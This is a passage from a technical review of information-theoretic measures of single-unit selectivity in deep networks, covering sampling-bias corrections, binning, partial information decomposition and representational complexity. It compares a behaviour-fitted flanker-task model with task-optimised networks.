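| Active for exactly one direction | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Active for half the images of one direction and for no others | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Active for 80 per cent of images of one direction and 20 per cent of the rest | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Active for 76 per cent of images of two directions and 24 per cent of the rest | 0.20 | 0.10 |

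A value of 0.1 is about a quarter of a perfect detector's score. A single unit with this value could be a moderately reliable detector of one direction, or it could prefer two directions about equally. A layer average of 0.1 could also come from a layer in which a quarter of the units are perfect detectors and the rest carry no information.

Dividing by the entropy puts every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score of a perfect detector still depends on the variable. A perfect detector for one of the seven layouts in the flanker game scores 0.21, while a perfect detector for one of 1,000 equally common image categories scores 0.001. A layer full of perfect category detectors would therefore score close to 0. This is a problem when comparing the height of the target profile with that of the layout profile, but not when comparing one variable across layers.

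### Sampling bias

Even a unit unrelated to the variable will score above zero. Suppose a unit spreads its activity evenly over ten bins regardless of which of four directions the target takes. With 2,500 images, each of the 40 combinations of bin and direction should hold about 62, but chance will put 55 in one and 70 in another. The formula counts this unevenness as information. These estimates can never be negative, so averaging over units does not cancel the chance errors.

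Neuroscientists met this problem early, because they can seldom show an animal the same stimulus thousands of times. Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, expressed the average error as a series in powers of 1/N. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated the leading terms so that researchers could subtract them. For a variable with S values, and with all R bins in use for each value, the leading term is

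bias ≈ (R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The formula follows from the bias in entropy estimates. An entropy estimated from a table with m cells is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the joint table has RS cells, far more than the R and S cells of the separate tables. The joint entropy is therefore underestimated the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information too high. The net error is (RS − 1) − (R − 1) − (S − 1) = (R − 1)(S − 1), multiplied by 1/(2N ln 2) bits.

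Applied to the published designs, with all bins in use and all values of a variable equally common, the formula gives these errors before any correction:

| Variable | R | S | N | Bias in bits | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAM, target direction | 10 | 4 | 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| VAM, layout | 10 | 7 | 2,500 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| VGG-16, luminosity | 20 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| VGG-16, edge orientation | 20 | 20 | 500 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

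For target direction in the VAM, the sampling bias is small, at about 4 per cent of a score of 0.1. It depends on how many bins a unit actually uses, as *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* points out, so it could shrink in late layers if their units used fewer bins. But a fall from ten bins to two would lower the normalised score by only about 0.0035, which is too little to produce a sizeable hunchback in this network.

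The 0.008 bits that a completely unrelated unit appears to carry matter for individual units near the bottom of the scale. A unit that only just passes the tests for a selective (+) unit carries less than that, about 0.005 bits, if its responses follow a bell curve.

Error bars do not reflect the bias in these information estimates. Jaffe and colleagues averaged over 75 models, and Muratore and colleagues repeated their measurements five times with new units and images and found very little variation. But every repetition used the same number of images and so had about the same bias. Paninski (2003) showed more generally that standard confidence intervals drastically underestimate the error of the most common information estimates.

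The correction is essential in VGG-16, and image category is the hardest case. Muratore and colleagues took their 1,500 images from the ImageNet validation set but did not state how many categories they cover. The ten categories they mention belong to a separate decoding test. The validation set has only 50 images in each of 1,000 categories, so 1,500 images must cover at least 30. With 30 categories, the uncorrected bias would be 0.26 bits, or 0.05 after normalisation. A unit unrelated to category could then score higher than a perfect detector of one category, which would score 0.04.

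A random draw from the whole validation set would cover about 780 categories, with roughly two images each. The formula then gives a bias of 7 bits, although 20 bins can carry at most 4.3 bits. The leading term no longer describes the error, so subtracting it would make no sense.

How well a correction works depends mainly on the number of images per value relative to the number of bins. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommended combining a shuffling procedure with one of several other corrections, and found that this removes the bias even with only as many trials per stimulus as possible responses. Thirty categories would give 50 images per category and 20 bins, which is well within that limit, while 780 categories would be far outside it. Muratore and colleagues used the Panzeri–Treves correction,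 not this combination, and Paninski warns that corrected estimates may still be biased when data are scarce.

The measurements in VGG-16 follow a study of rat neurons, *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (Tafazoli et al., 2017). That study had an average of only 26.5 trials per stimulus, so it sorted each neuron's spike counts into just three bins with equal numbers of responses. Using fewer bins reduces the bias from scarce data but loses detail, since three bins can carry at most 1.58 bits.

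For a trained network, the easiest safeguard is to shuffle the labels. The researcher assigns the directions to the images at random, recalculates the information and subtracts the result, which can only reflect chance. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100 such shuffles for cortical recordings. The method slightly underestimates high information and works best when the true value is low, as it would be for most units in a distributed code. Muratore and colleagues' untrained network provides another partial safeguard. It used the same number of images and bins as the trained network, but its category information showed no trend with depth, so the size of the table alone is unlikely to explain the late rise in the trained network.

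### Target information from the flankers

The restriction to incongruent images affects the profile for target direction more than sampling bias does. Jaffe and colleagues adopted the restriction for the decoders and kept it for all other analyses of the activations "simply for convenience".

On an incongruent image, the flanker direction rules out one of the four target directions. If the other three are equally likely, the uncertainty about the target falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the flanker direction alone carries 0.415 bits about the target, a normalised value of 0.21. It would carry only half as much in the full set of test images, about half of which are congruent. Using only incongruent images helps with the decoder, because a guess based on the flankers succeeds on only a third of them, compared with half of all images. But for the information measure, it doubles the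 dependence between the target and flanker directions.

This dependence is the reason that a perfect detector of left-pointing flankers scores 0.06 for target direction. The detector is active for a quarter of the incongruent images and then leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the target. When it is silent, the target points left with probability 1/3 and in each of the other directions with probability 2/9, which leaves 1.975 bits. Its information about the target is

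2 − (0.25 × 1.585 + 0.75 × 1.975) = 0.12 bits

which is 15 per cent of what it carries about flanker direction. For a unit with only a weak preference for one flanker direction, the share is about 11 per cent, and for a unit that identifies all four it is 21 per cent. These are calculations from the published design and assume that the directions are equally common. Jaffe and colleagues do not report such values.

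Single-unit information about flankers also has a hunchback profile, which must add a small hunchback to the profile for targets. If the average flanker score fell by 0.10 between layers 4 and 6, this effect alone would lower the target score by 0.01 to 0.02. A fall of a few hundredths in target information might therefore have no other cause, though a large fall would need one.

Researchers could remove the effect without new recordings. They could include the congruent images and weight them so that all sixteen combinations of target and flanker direction count equally. The flanker direction would then carry no information about the target. They could also calculate target information separately for each flanker direction and average the results.

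### Binned information in deterministic networks

A more basic objection, which arose in a dispute about whole layers, is that binned activity may not yield mutual information at all. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns and treated each layer as a single variable. They sorted each neuron's activity into 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1 and calculated how much information the layer's combined state carried about the input and the label. The information about the input appeared to fall during most of training, which they interpreted as compression, a gradual discarding of irrelevant detail.

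Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, summarise the criticism that Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues published in 2019. A network of this kind is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. Different inputs almost always produce different activity, even if the difference is tiny, so the exact state of a layer identifies the input. The true mutual information between input and layer is therefore infinite if the inputs vary continuously, or equal to the inputs' entropy if there is a finite set of them, and it cannot fall during training in either case. The experiments instead picked up changes in how many inputs landed in the same combination of bins, which depends on how closely their activity clusters.

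The same reasoning applies to a single unit in the VAM, where all the randomness enters after the network. If the unit's exact activation differs for each of the 2,500 images, that activation identifies the image and therefore the target direction. Without bins, the unit's normalised information would be 1 even if it had no directional preference. A unit with no preference that is positive for 60 per cent of the images would score 0.6. Jaffe and colleagues report finite and varied information values only because they used ten bins.

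A single-unit value therefore depends on the number of bins. With ten bins, it measures how well someone could tell the target direction from a unit's activity if they could distinguish only ten levels of it. For example, suppose a unit's activity ranges from 0 to 1 over all the images, but is 0.61 for nearly every left-pointing target and 0.64 for nearly every other target. With ten bins of equal width, both values fall into the same bin and the unit scores almost zero. With fifty bins, it scores close to 0.41. The next layer adds no noise and could amplify the difference of 0.03, so ten bins can miss a distinction that the network uses. The profile may therefore fall because the activity levels for different directions have moved closer together relative to each unit's range, even if the network has not lost the distinction.

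The single-unit values are not arbitrary despite this objection, because the bin number is a well-defined variable with finite information about direction. Ten bins are also coarse enough that each holds about 250 images if the unit fills them evenly. The objection applies much more strongly to the whole-layer calculation, where the number of possible states multiplies with every neuron. Ten neurons with 30 bins each have about 590 trillion combinations, against 4,096 inputs. For a single unit, clustering by direction is also close to the ordinary meaning of selectivity. The objection does limit what can be concluded from an absolute value such as 0.1, and it makes testing several bin widths more important.

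The hunchback shape does not conflict with information theory. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby relied on the data-processing inequality, which holds that a layer computed only from the previous one cannot contain more information about the label than the previous one does. This inequality applies to whole layers. As Muratore and colleagues stress, an average over single units can rise and fall with depth because each unit draws on many units in the layer before it.

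Two established methods give information in a network a firmer meaning. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every activation so that very small differences no longer identified an input, but the researcher must then decide how much noise to add. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only a few distinct values. The levels in the table are then the ones the next layer receives, so the researcher doesn't have to choose bins. Applying this method to the flanker task would mean retraining the VAMs with perhaps ten levels per unit and checking whether single-unit information still peaked in layer 4.

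## How a layer can hold information that its single units lack

The data-processing inequality limits the information in a whole layer but not in its single units. It follows from writing in two ways the information that two successive layers, L₁ and L₂, together carry about the task variable Y. Once L₁ is known, L₂ adds nothing, so the two together carry I(Y;L₁). Starting from L₂ instead, they carry I(Y;L₂) plus whatever L₁ still adds. Therefore

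I(Y;L₂) = I(Y;L₁) − I(Y;L₁|L₂)

The last term is never negative, so the total can stay level or fall with depth but never rise.

The pixels of a flanker image already settle the target direction. When linear decoding in the VAM improves over the first four layers, the network has not gained information about the target. It has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. (The inequality covers the full feature maps, not the table of channel maxima that the decoder used. The maxima of layer 4 depend on the whole maps of layer 3, so the table can gain information with depth.)

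Single-unit information depends on format in a different way, because it measures what one unit reveals without the others.

### Pooling many weak units

A target points left or right equally often, so its direction has an entropy of 1 bit. Across images with the same target, a unit's activity follows a normal distribution. The usual measure of how well a unit separates the two directions is d′, the difference between its two mean activities divided by the standard deviation around each mean. The best rule for one unit is to place a cut-off halfway between the means, which gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

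With a d′ of 0.3, the cut-off lies only 0.15 standard deviations from each mean, so the unit is right 56 per cent of the time. It carries 0.016 bits of information.

If 256 such units vary independently and their activities are added, the difference between the two means grows 256-fold, but the standard deviation grows only 16-fold, the square root of 256. The sum therefore has a d′ of 16 × 0.3 = 4.8, gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time and carries 0.97 bits. A single unit in the next layer could compute this sum, so single-unit information can jump from 0.016 to 0.97 bits between layers without any gain in the layer's total information.

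The pooled accuracy of 99 per cent requires the 256 units to vary independently among images with the same target. But many units may respond to the same irrelevant difference between images, such as position. If every pair of units had a correlation of 0.1 among images with the same target, pooled accuracy would drop to 68 per cent.

### Turning the axes

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) describes images as points in a space with one axis per neuron, where a neuron's tuning curve is the projection of the points onto its axis. Rotating all the points together preserves every distance and angle between them. It usually changes the tuning curves substantially, although some rotations only swap them between neurons.

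Suppose one unit in a layer of 256 has a d′ of 4.8, while the other 255 vary by the same amount but independently of the target. The difference between left and right then lies along that unit's axis. A suitable rotation places this difference at the same angle to all 256 axes, so each unit receives one sixteenth of the separation, a d′ of 0.3. The rotation turns one nearly perfect detector into the distributed code of 256 weak units described above.

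A linear support vector machine performs equally well before and after the rotation, because it maximises the margin between classes and rotation preserves distances. The participation ratio is also unchanged, since the variances of the activations along their principal axes don't depend on where the unit axes lie. Only the single-unit values change, with the detector falling from 0.97 to 0.016 bits and the other 255 units rising from zero to 0.016 bits.

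The unit axes are not arbitrary, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. In a purely linear network they would be, because one set of weights could apply any rotation and the next set could undo it. With a ReLU in between, the rotation changes the result. If two units receive inputs of 1 and −1, the ReLU outputs 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The axes matter less to the next layer, because it begins by taking weighted sums of the units' outputs.

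### Information that only combinations carry

Pooling adds up weak evidence from single units, but in other codes the single units can have none. For example, two on/off units might be active independently, each half the time, with the target pointing left when exactly one is active and right otherwise, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Knowing one unit leaves left and right equally likely, so each unit alone carries 0 bits about the direction, while the pair determines it and carries 1 bit. Information that units carry only in combination is called synergy.

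A linear decoder cannot solve XOR, because no weighted sum with a cut-off classifies more than three of the four input combinations correctly. XOR therefore cannot explain the accurate decoding in the VAM's late layers.

A linear decoder can use another kind of synergy. Suppose unit B's activity equals the vertical position of the flock, in ten equally common steps from 0 to 9, and unit A's activity is the same number, plus 1 if the target points left. Unit B alone carries no information about the target's direction. Unit A determines the direction only when its activity is 0 or 10, which happens in a tenth of the images, so it carries 0.1 bits. Subtracting B from A removes the position and leaves only the direction, so the pair carries the full 1 bit.

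A linear decoder can make such subtractions across hundreds of units, so it can be highly accurate even when few units favour one direction at all. Some of the useful units may carry no information about the target on their own.

### What the layer average hides

Each layer in the table has 256 units, and a decoder that uses all of them is right 99 per cent of the time.

| Layer | Accuracy of the best single unit | Mean single-unit information (bits) |
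|---|---|---|
| 1 unit with d′ = 4.8, 255 uninformative | 99% | 0.004 |
| 16 units with d′ = 1.2, 240 uninformative | 73% | 0.014 |
| 256 units with d′ = 0.3 | 56% | 0.016 |
| 256 exact copies of one unit with d′ = 4.8 | 99% | 0.97 |

A researcher who measured only the mean information per unit and the decoding performance could not tell the codes in the second and third layers apart. In the second layer, 16 fairly good detectors carry 0.22 bits each and the other units contribute nothing. In the third, no unit does much better than chance. The means are still nearly equal, and decoding is identical because √16 × 1.2 and √256 × 0.3 both equal 4.8.

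The first row is even harder to reconcile with the inference from the VAM, which links a more distributed code with a lower mean. This row has the most specialised code but the lowest mean, and spreading the variable evenly over all the units, as in the third row, raises the mean fourfold. The last row has a high mean because its units carry copies of the variable. The mean depends strongly on how many units repeat the same information, which is a different property from specialisation.

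A histogram of single-unit values would distinguish the second layer, where 16 units have 0.22 bits each and the rest have zero, from the third, where every unit has 0.016 bits. For the VAM, the counts of selective and complex units partly serve this purpose.

### Redundancy, synergy and unique information

Partial information decomposition, or PID, sorts the information that several units carry about a variable by which units give access to it. For two units there are four parts: redundant information R, available from either unit; unique information U₁ and U₂, available from only one of them; and synergistic information S, available only from both together. The parts make up the ordinary mutual information as follows:

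I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Adding the first two lines counts R twice and leaves out S. Subtracting their sum from the third gives

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − [I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y)] = S − R

For XOR, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and all of it is synergy. For two perfect copies of a left/right detector, it is 1 − 2 = −1 bit, which indicates redundancy. For units A and B in the subtraction example, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits.

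A difference of zero is ambiguous, because synergy and redundancy may both be absent or may cancel out. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) construct a case with four units and a variable made of two independent bits. The first two units encode one bit by XOR, and the last two both copy the other bit. The single units carry 0, 0, 1 and 1 bits, which add up to the 2 bits of the whole. Two units that each copied a different bit would give the same sum without any redundancy or synergy.

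Mutual information alone cannot separate R from S. As Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, it gives three equations for four unknowns. A definition of redundancy would supply the fourth equation, but classical information theory does not contain one, according to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026).

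The simplest proposal sets R to the smaller of the two single-unit values, but this can greatly overstate the redundancy. Suppose one unit is active for left and right arrows and another for left and up. Each carries 1 bit about the four directions, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the units carry different information and together identify the direction. Riedl and Rosas treat the rule as an upper bound in general. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but some of the requirements behind them contradict one another, so no definition suits every purpose.

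Even this crude rule distinguishes the layers, which the mean could not do. Each of the 256 weak units has the same 0.016 bits, so the rule counts that amount as shared by all of them. It is under 2 per cent of the layer's 0.97 bits, and the remaining 98 per cent is available only from combinations of units. In the layer with 16 stronger detectors, a single detector provides 23 per cent of the total and combinations provide the other 77 per cent. PID therefore classes most of the gain from pooling as synergy, even though pooling weak evidence is much simpler than XOR.

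The full decomposition is practical only for very small layers. With more units, information can also be redundant between one unit and a pair, or between two different pairs, and each arrangement needs its own term. Five units require 7,579 terms and six require over 7.8 million, so a full decomposition of a VAM layer with 128 channels is infeasible.

### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues reduced the thousands of terms to one number. For each term α, they take the smallest number of units that gives access to its information, m(α). Representational complexity is the average of these numbers, weighted by the amount of information Π(α) in each term:

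C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(X;Y)

C is 1 if single units give access to all the information in the layer, and n if none of it is available without all n units. A shift from specialised units to a distributed code should therefore raise C.

The published toy examples show how the scale behaves:

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| 4 or 16 labels, with one on/off unit for each label | 1 |
| 4 labels as two binary digits, with each digit on two units | 1.21 |
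| 16 labels as four binary digits, with one unit for each digit | 1.67 |
| XOR of two units with eight levels of activity | 1.89 |
| The same rule extended to three units | 2.83 |

In the third row, identifying a label takes all four units, but C is far below 4 because each digit alone narrows down the label.

These numbers depend on the definition of redundancy. The one behind them, called shared exclusions, asks how much more probable the correct label t becomes for someone who learns only that at least one of two units has its observed value:

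log₂ [ P(t | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / P(t) ]

The redundancy is the average of this quantity over all cases, and it can be positive even when one of the units carries no information about the label. For example, one on/off unit might copy a two-valued label while another is random and independent of it. Learning that at least one of them has its observed value rules out one of the four combinations and raises the label's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula counts this as 0.415 bits of redundancy. To keep the equations balanced, the random unit is assigned −0.415 bits of unique information and the pair 0.415 bits of synergy. C is then 1.42, the same as for XOR with two on/off units, even though one unit determines the label by itself in this example.

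So irrelevant activity can raise C. If a deep layer discards variation unrelated to the label, C may fall even if the useful units respond as before. This matters for interpreting what Ehrlich and colleagues found in trained networks.

### Complexity in trained networks

Ehrlich and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of five units each, and ten output units, one per digit. The hidden layers were just small enough for a full decomposition. Each hidden unit could take only eight levels of activity, during both training and analysis, so the data-processing inequality holds from layer to layer. Twenty networks with different starting weights reached about 99.9 per cent accuracy on the training images and 95 per cent on new ones.

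Complexity fell during training and from each five-unit layer to the next. In the Bernstein Network's news report *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), Ehrlich explained that towards the output the information is spread over fewer neurons and "the neurons become specialised". Jaffe and colleagues inferred the opposite shift in the VAM.

The output format alone does not explain the fall in complexity. The hidden layers could have been coming to resemble the output, where each digit has its own unit and C is 1. To test this, Ehrlich and colleagues trained another 20 networks with four output units that encoded the digit in binary. Complexity still fell, and in the hidden layers it dropped below that of the binary output.

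They also looked at a wider layer with ten units, using networks with four activity levels. When they picked five of the ten units at random, the measured complexity declined noisily over training. This method is unreliable because information that seems to require two of the chosen units may be available from a single unit left out of the sample. Merging the ten units into five pairs is safer, because the true complexity must then lie between the value for the pairs and twice that value. The value for the pairs declined over training much as the complexity of the five-unit layers did.

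The network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 128, 32, 5 and 5 units. Complexity again declined over training and with depth. But only the last two hidden layers were narrow enough for a full decomposition, so the comparison by depth is between those two layers alone, just before the output.

A decline in complexity does not prove that a network has found a general rule. In MNIST networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, complexity on the training images also declined after peaking around the 200th pass through the data. The local intrinsic dimension of the activity fell during training without any consistent order across the layers, so a measure that ignores the label would have missed the trend with depth.

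### A version that needs no definition of redundancy

The objection about irrelevant units would be serious if the case rested on C alone. Gutknecht and colleagues avoid it by dividing the summed information of the single units by the information of the whole layer:

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

They prove that r̄ equals the average number of single units that give access to a piece of information, under any definition of redundancy. Three copies of a perfect unit give 3, and XOR gives 0. A perfect unit paired with a coin toss gives 1, because only the perfect unit carries the information.

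In each of ten MNIST networks of the same kind, r̄ was lower in the first of the three five-unit layers than in the two deeper ones, although the order of those two varied. Repeating the training and analysis with six or ten activity levels preserved the main trends. The move towards information in single units is thus not an artefact of the shared-exclusions formula.

The networks classified 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly, so each hidden layer must have carried at least 3.30 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify ten equally common digits. Because this total is almost fixed and each layer has five units, r̄ is proportional to mean single-unit information. The rise in r̄ from the first of these layers to the deeper ones means that mean single-unit information must also have risen, whereas we would expect a fall from the VAM's convolutional layers.

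Gutknecht and colleagues qualify the word "specialised", because C is 1 both when only one particular unit provides a piece of information and when many units each provide it. They therefore measured how many individual units are indispensable for obtaining a piece of information. This number was lower in the deeper layers, while r̄ was higher, so they describe the code as redundant and robust. Five units also could not include a separate detector for each of ten digits.

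The same formula relates the VAM's profile to redundancy. When a layer as a whole identifies the target, its redundancy r̄ is the number of active units multiplied by the normalised mean. A layer with 128 active channels and a mean of 0.1 would have an r̄ of 12.8. Layers 4 and 5 have the same number of channels, so if similar shares of them are active, redundancy falls between these layers by the same proportion as the mean. Layer 6 has twice as many channels, so the mean could halve again there without any loss of redundancy. The fully connected layer has four times as many units as layer 6 and a higher mean, so redundancy rises more than fourfold if the active shares are similar.

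A fall in redundancy does not by itself establish a shift to a distributed code. Synergy is certain only when r̄ drops below 1, because the information in the single units then adds up to less than the information in the whole layer. In layer 6, with all 256 channels active, the normalised mean would have to fall below 1/256, or about 0.004. Sampling error alone would give a completely uninformative unit about that value in this design, so the mean could hardly establish synergy.

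### How both results could hold

The two studies examined different parts of a network. The decomposed layers in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were narrow, fully connected layers close to the output. Single-unit information also rises in the VAM's fully connected layer, so the results agree for this type of layer. Single-unit information falls in the VAM's convolutional layers, but no one has decomposed those. The layers also differ greatly in width. A layer of 128 channels has room for many copies of a detector, far more than a layer of five units.

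The measures also respond to different changes. A layer of 128 units might have 64 perfect detectors, 16 for each of four directions, and 64 units that respond only to position. If a later layer has one detector per direction and 124 units that respond to position, the normalised mean falls from 0.20 to 0.013, although the later code is just as specialised and single units still signal the target without error. In the VAM, such a loss of duplicate detectors could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it, because Jaffe and colleagues found that the shares of selective (−) and complex units grew.

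Finally, Ehrlich's networks learned to produce the correct label, whereas the VAM learned to reproduce a person's errors and response times. The task-optimised models of Jaffe and colleagues also learned correct answers, so they are the closest comparison to Ehrlich's networks. In layers 5 and 6, these models had higher single-unit information than the VAM, a larger share of selective (+) units and fewer complex ones, although a decoder read the target about equally well from both kinds of network. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from fitting the VAM to human behaviour.

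## Why the information falls in late layers and returns before the output

Single-unit information in the VAM falls after layer 4 and rises again in the fully connected layer, possibly for different reasons. Only one experiment bears directly on the fall. In it, Jaffe and colleagues compared the VAM with task-optimised models, which used the same network but learned to predict something different. They ran no such experiment on the rise, so explanations for it rest mainly on evidence from other networks.

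### The task-optimised models

For each of the 75 VAMs, Jaffe and colleagues trained a second network on the same participant's images. It had the same layers and starting weights, but its four outputs were probabilities instead of drift rates. It was trained to raise the probability of the true target direction, without using the participant's choices or response times. These networks were no less accurate on incongruent images than on congruent ones, so they did not reproduce the human congruency effect.

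The table compares layers 5 and 6 of the two kinds of model.

| Measure | Task-optimised models relative to VAMs |
|---|---|
| Single-unit information about target direction | substantially higher |
| Single-unit information about flanker direction | substantially higher |
| Single-unit information about position | slightly higher or about equal |
| Single-unit information about layout | lower |
| Decoding of target direction, flanker direction and position | similar |
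| Decoding of layout | notably lower |
| Participation ratio | smaller rise |
| Share of selective (+) units | higher |
| Share of complex units | lower |

In the first four layers, the participation ratio was almost identical in the two kinds of model. In the fully connected layer, it dropped sharply in both but remained somewhat higher in the VAMs.

Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the task-optimised models kept a simpler code than the VAM, with separate groups of units for different directions. They attributed this to the fact that only the VAM has to reproduce the effects of layout, position and flankers on human responses.

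The layout results fit this explanation, since layout does not help the task-optimised models give the correct answer and they retain less information about it. The flanker results fit less well, because single units in the task-optimised models carried more information about flanker direction than those in the VAMs, although it is just as useless for giving the correct answer. The VAMs' units also did not carry more information about position than the task-optimised models' units, even though position affected the response times of more participants than layout did.

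The comparison shows that architecture alone does not determine how much information single units carry in layers 5 and 6. Two sets of networks with the same layers and nearly the same decoding accuracy for direction differed substantially in single-unit information. But a higher value in the task-optimised models could mean that the information fell less after layer 4 or did not fall at all.

### Unequal training and shared starting weights

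Jaffe and colleagues analysed the VAMs after 12,800 weight updates, or 200 passes through the training images. They analysed the task-optimised models after only 1,600 updates, or 25 passes, because these models converged much sooner. The two groups therefore differ in their training objective, and the VAMs were also trained for eight times as long.

Selectivity can change a great deal during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked it in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier whose layers form four successive modules. Average class selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first pass through the images, then fell quickly in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

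Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They measured class separation, which is high when images of the same class produce much more similar activity than images in general. Under softmax cross-entropy, the training objective of the task-optimised models, class separation peaked early and then fell.

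The task-optimised models may therefore have had more selective units partly because their training stopped earlier. The evidence from ResNet-50 is only suggestive, because layers 5 and 6 are the last convolutional layers of the flanker network, and selectivity did not recede in ResNet-50's last module. Measuring both kinds of model at both stages would test this directly. It would take little compute, since a VAM took about an hour to train on one graphics card.

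The two groups shared a random seed, so different starting weights cannot explain the difference between them, although the result might not hold for other seeds. Both groups also began with the same pretrained filters in layers 1 and 2, which might affect how information builds up in the early layers but cannot by themselves account for that difference.

### Human data or a different loss function

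Even with equal training, the VAM would differ from the network it is compared with in two ways at once. It learns from human responses instead of correct answers, and it uses a different loss function, the formula that scores the network's outputs during training.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the same labels with nine objectives and found that the networks' representations differed consistently only in the last third of the layers. Class separation in the last hidden layer ranged from 0.349 with softmax cross-entropy to 0.845 with squared error, while accuracy stayed between 77.0 and 77.9 per cent. The VAMs and task-optimised models also differ in dimensionality mainly in their late layers, so the loss function could cause some of the effect that Jaffe and colleagues attribute to human behaviour.

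Researchers could separate the two by fitting a VAM to correct choices with response times shuffled among the trials. The accumulator and its loss function would stay the same, but layout and position would no longer predict the response times. If single-unit information in layers 5 and 6 then rose to the level of the task-optimised models, the human data would be the likely cause of the lower information in the original VAM.

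Research on neural collapse suggests one way the training objective could affect the late layers. In neural collapse, a classifier late in training tends to give nearly the same last-layer activity to all images of a class. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, studied networks that output continuous numbers, such as a car's speed and steering angle. In several layers near the output, activity shrank to about as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. Within those dimensions, it kept the graded structure of the targets instead of gathering at a few points.

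The VAM also has continuous outputs, and two images with left-pointing targets may need different drift rates. The network may therefore preserve differences between images with the same target up to its output, which would make a unit's activity a less reliable indicator of direction.

This explanation is a conjecture, because Jaffe and colleagues did not test either kind of model for collapse. Rangamani and Unal also found that collapse in their networks required weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and the published training procedure for the VAM does not include it.

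### Mixing the target with other variables

The main explanation Jaffe and colleagues suggest for the fall is that late units respond to combinations of features. The unit classes cannot confirm this because they are based only on target direction. The decoders' success in new layouts and positions cannot confirm it either, because the decoders read the whole layer rather than single units.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect mixing. They show that a ReLU network can behave like several linear networks, each active for only some inputs. In their main task, a network had to name the properties of objects, and some of the correct answers depended on which of three contexts it was given. The network developed pathways that were each active in two contexts, rather than a separate pathway for each context, and the pathways cancelled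 one another's errors. Sharing was faster to learn because a connection used in several contexts receives a training signal from more examples.

The tendency grew stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers. That result comes from comparing whole networks, so it does not imply that mixing must increase from layer to layer within a network. The flanker task also has the same correct rule in every layout. Layout acts as a context only in the VAM, where it changes the drift rates, and this could help explain why the VAM has more complex units.

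The theory in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives less reason to expect units to mix target and flanker direction. According to this theory, whether variables should share units in an energy-efficient network depends on which combinations of their values occur. All sixteen combinations of target and flanker direction occur in Lost in Migration, which favours separate units. However, the VAM's training does not explicitly penalise energy use, so the theory may not apply.

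Mixing would be easy to test with the existing models by calculating how much information each unit carries about the twelve incongruent combinations of target and flanker direction. If units in layers 5 and 6 mix the two directions, this joint information should fall less than the information about each direction separately. If the units' activity has simply become less varied, the joint information should fall as well. With 2,500 images and ten bins, the sampling bias would be only about 0.03 bits.

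A layer may keep variables separate even if its individual units mix them. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, on eleven cognitive tasks. For one pair of tasks, 74 per cent of the units specialised in one task when the network's activation function was softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but 30 per cent did when it was tanh, an S-shaped function. The tanh network still kept the two tasks in largely separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in activity space that need not line up with individual units.

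The VAM shows a similar separation. Jaffe and colleagues found that the subspaces their decoders used for target and flanker direction were closely aligned in layer 3 and became more nearly perpendicular in later layers, while single units became less informative about both. But this separation probably does not cause the fall, since the task-optimised models separated the two subspaces more strongly and still had higher single-unit information.

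The activation function cannot explain the change with depth either, because every hidden layer of the VAM uses a ReLU. However, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) found in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* that ReLU units tend to specialise for regions of the input space, while tanh units tend to follow the task's labels. A region could correspond to a particular combination of target, flankers and layout, so this specialisation could look like mixing when measured against target direction alone.

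### Expansion of dimensionality

The participation ratio rises in the same two layers where single-unit information falls, and it rises less in the task-optimised models, where single units remain more informative. Units may become less informative because differences between images with the same target spread into more dimensions. But no experiment changed the dimensionality while holding everything else constant, so the training objective could have caused both changes.

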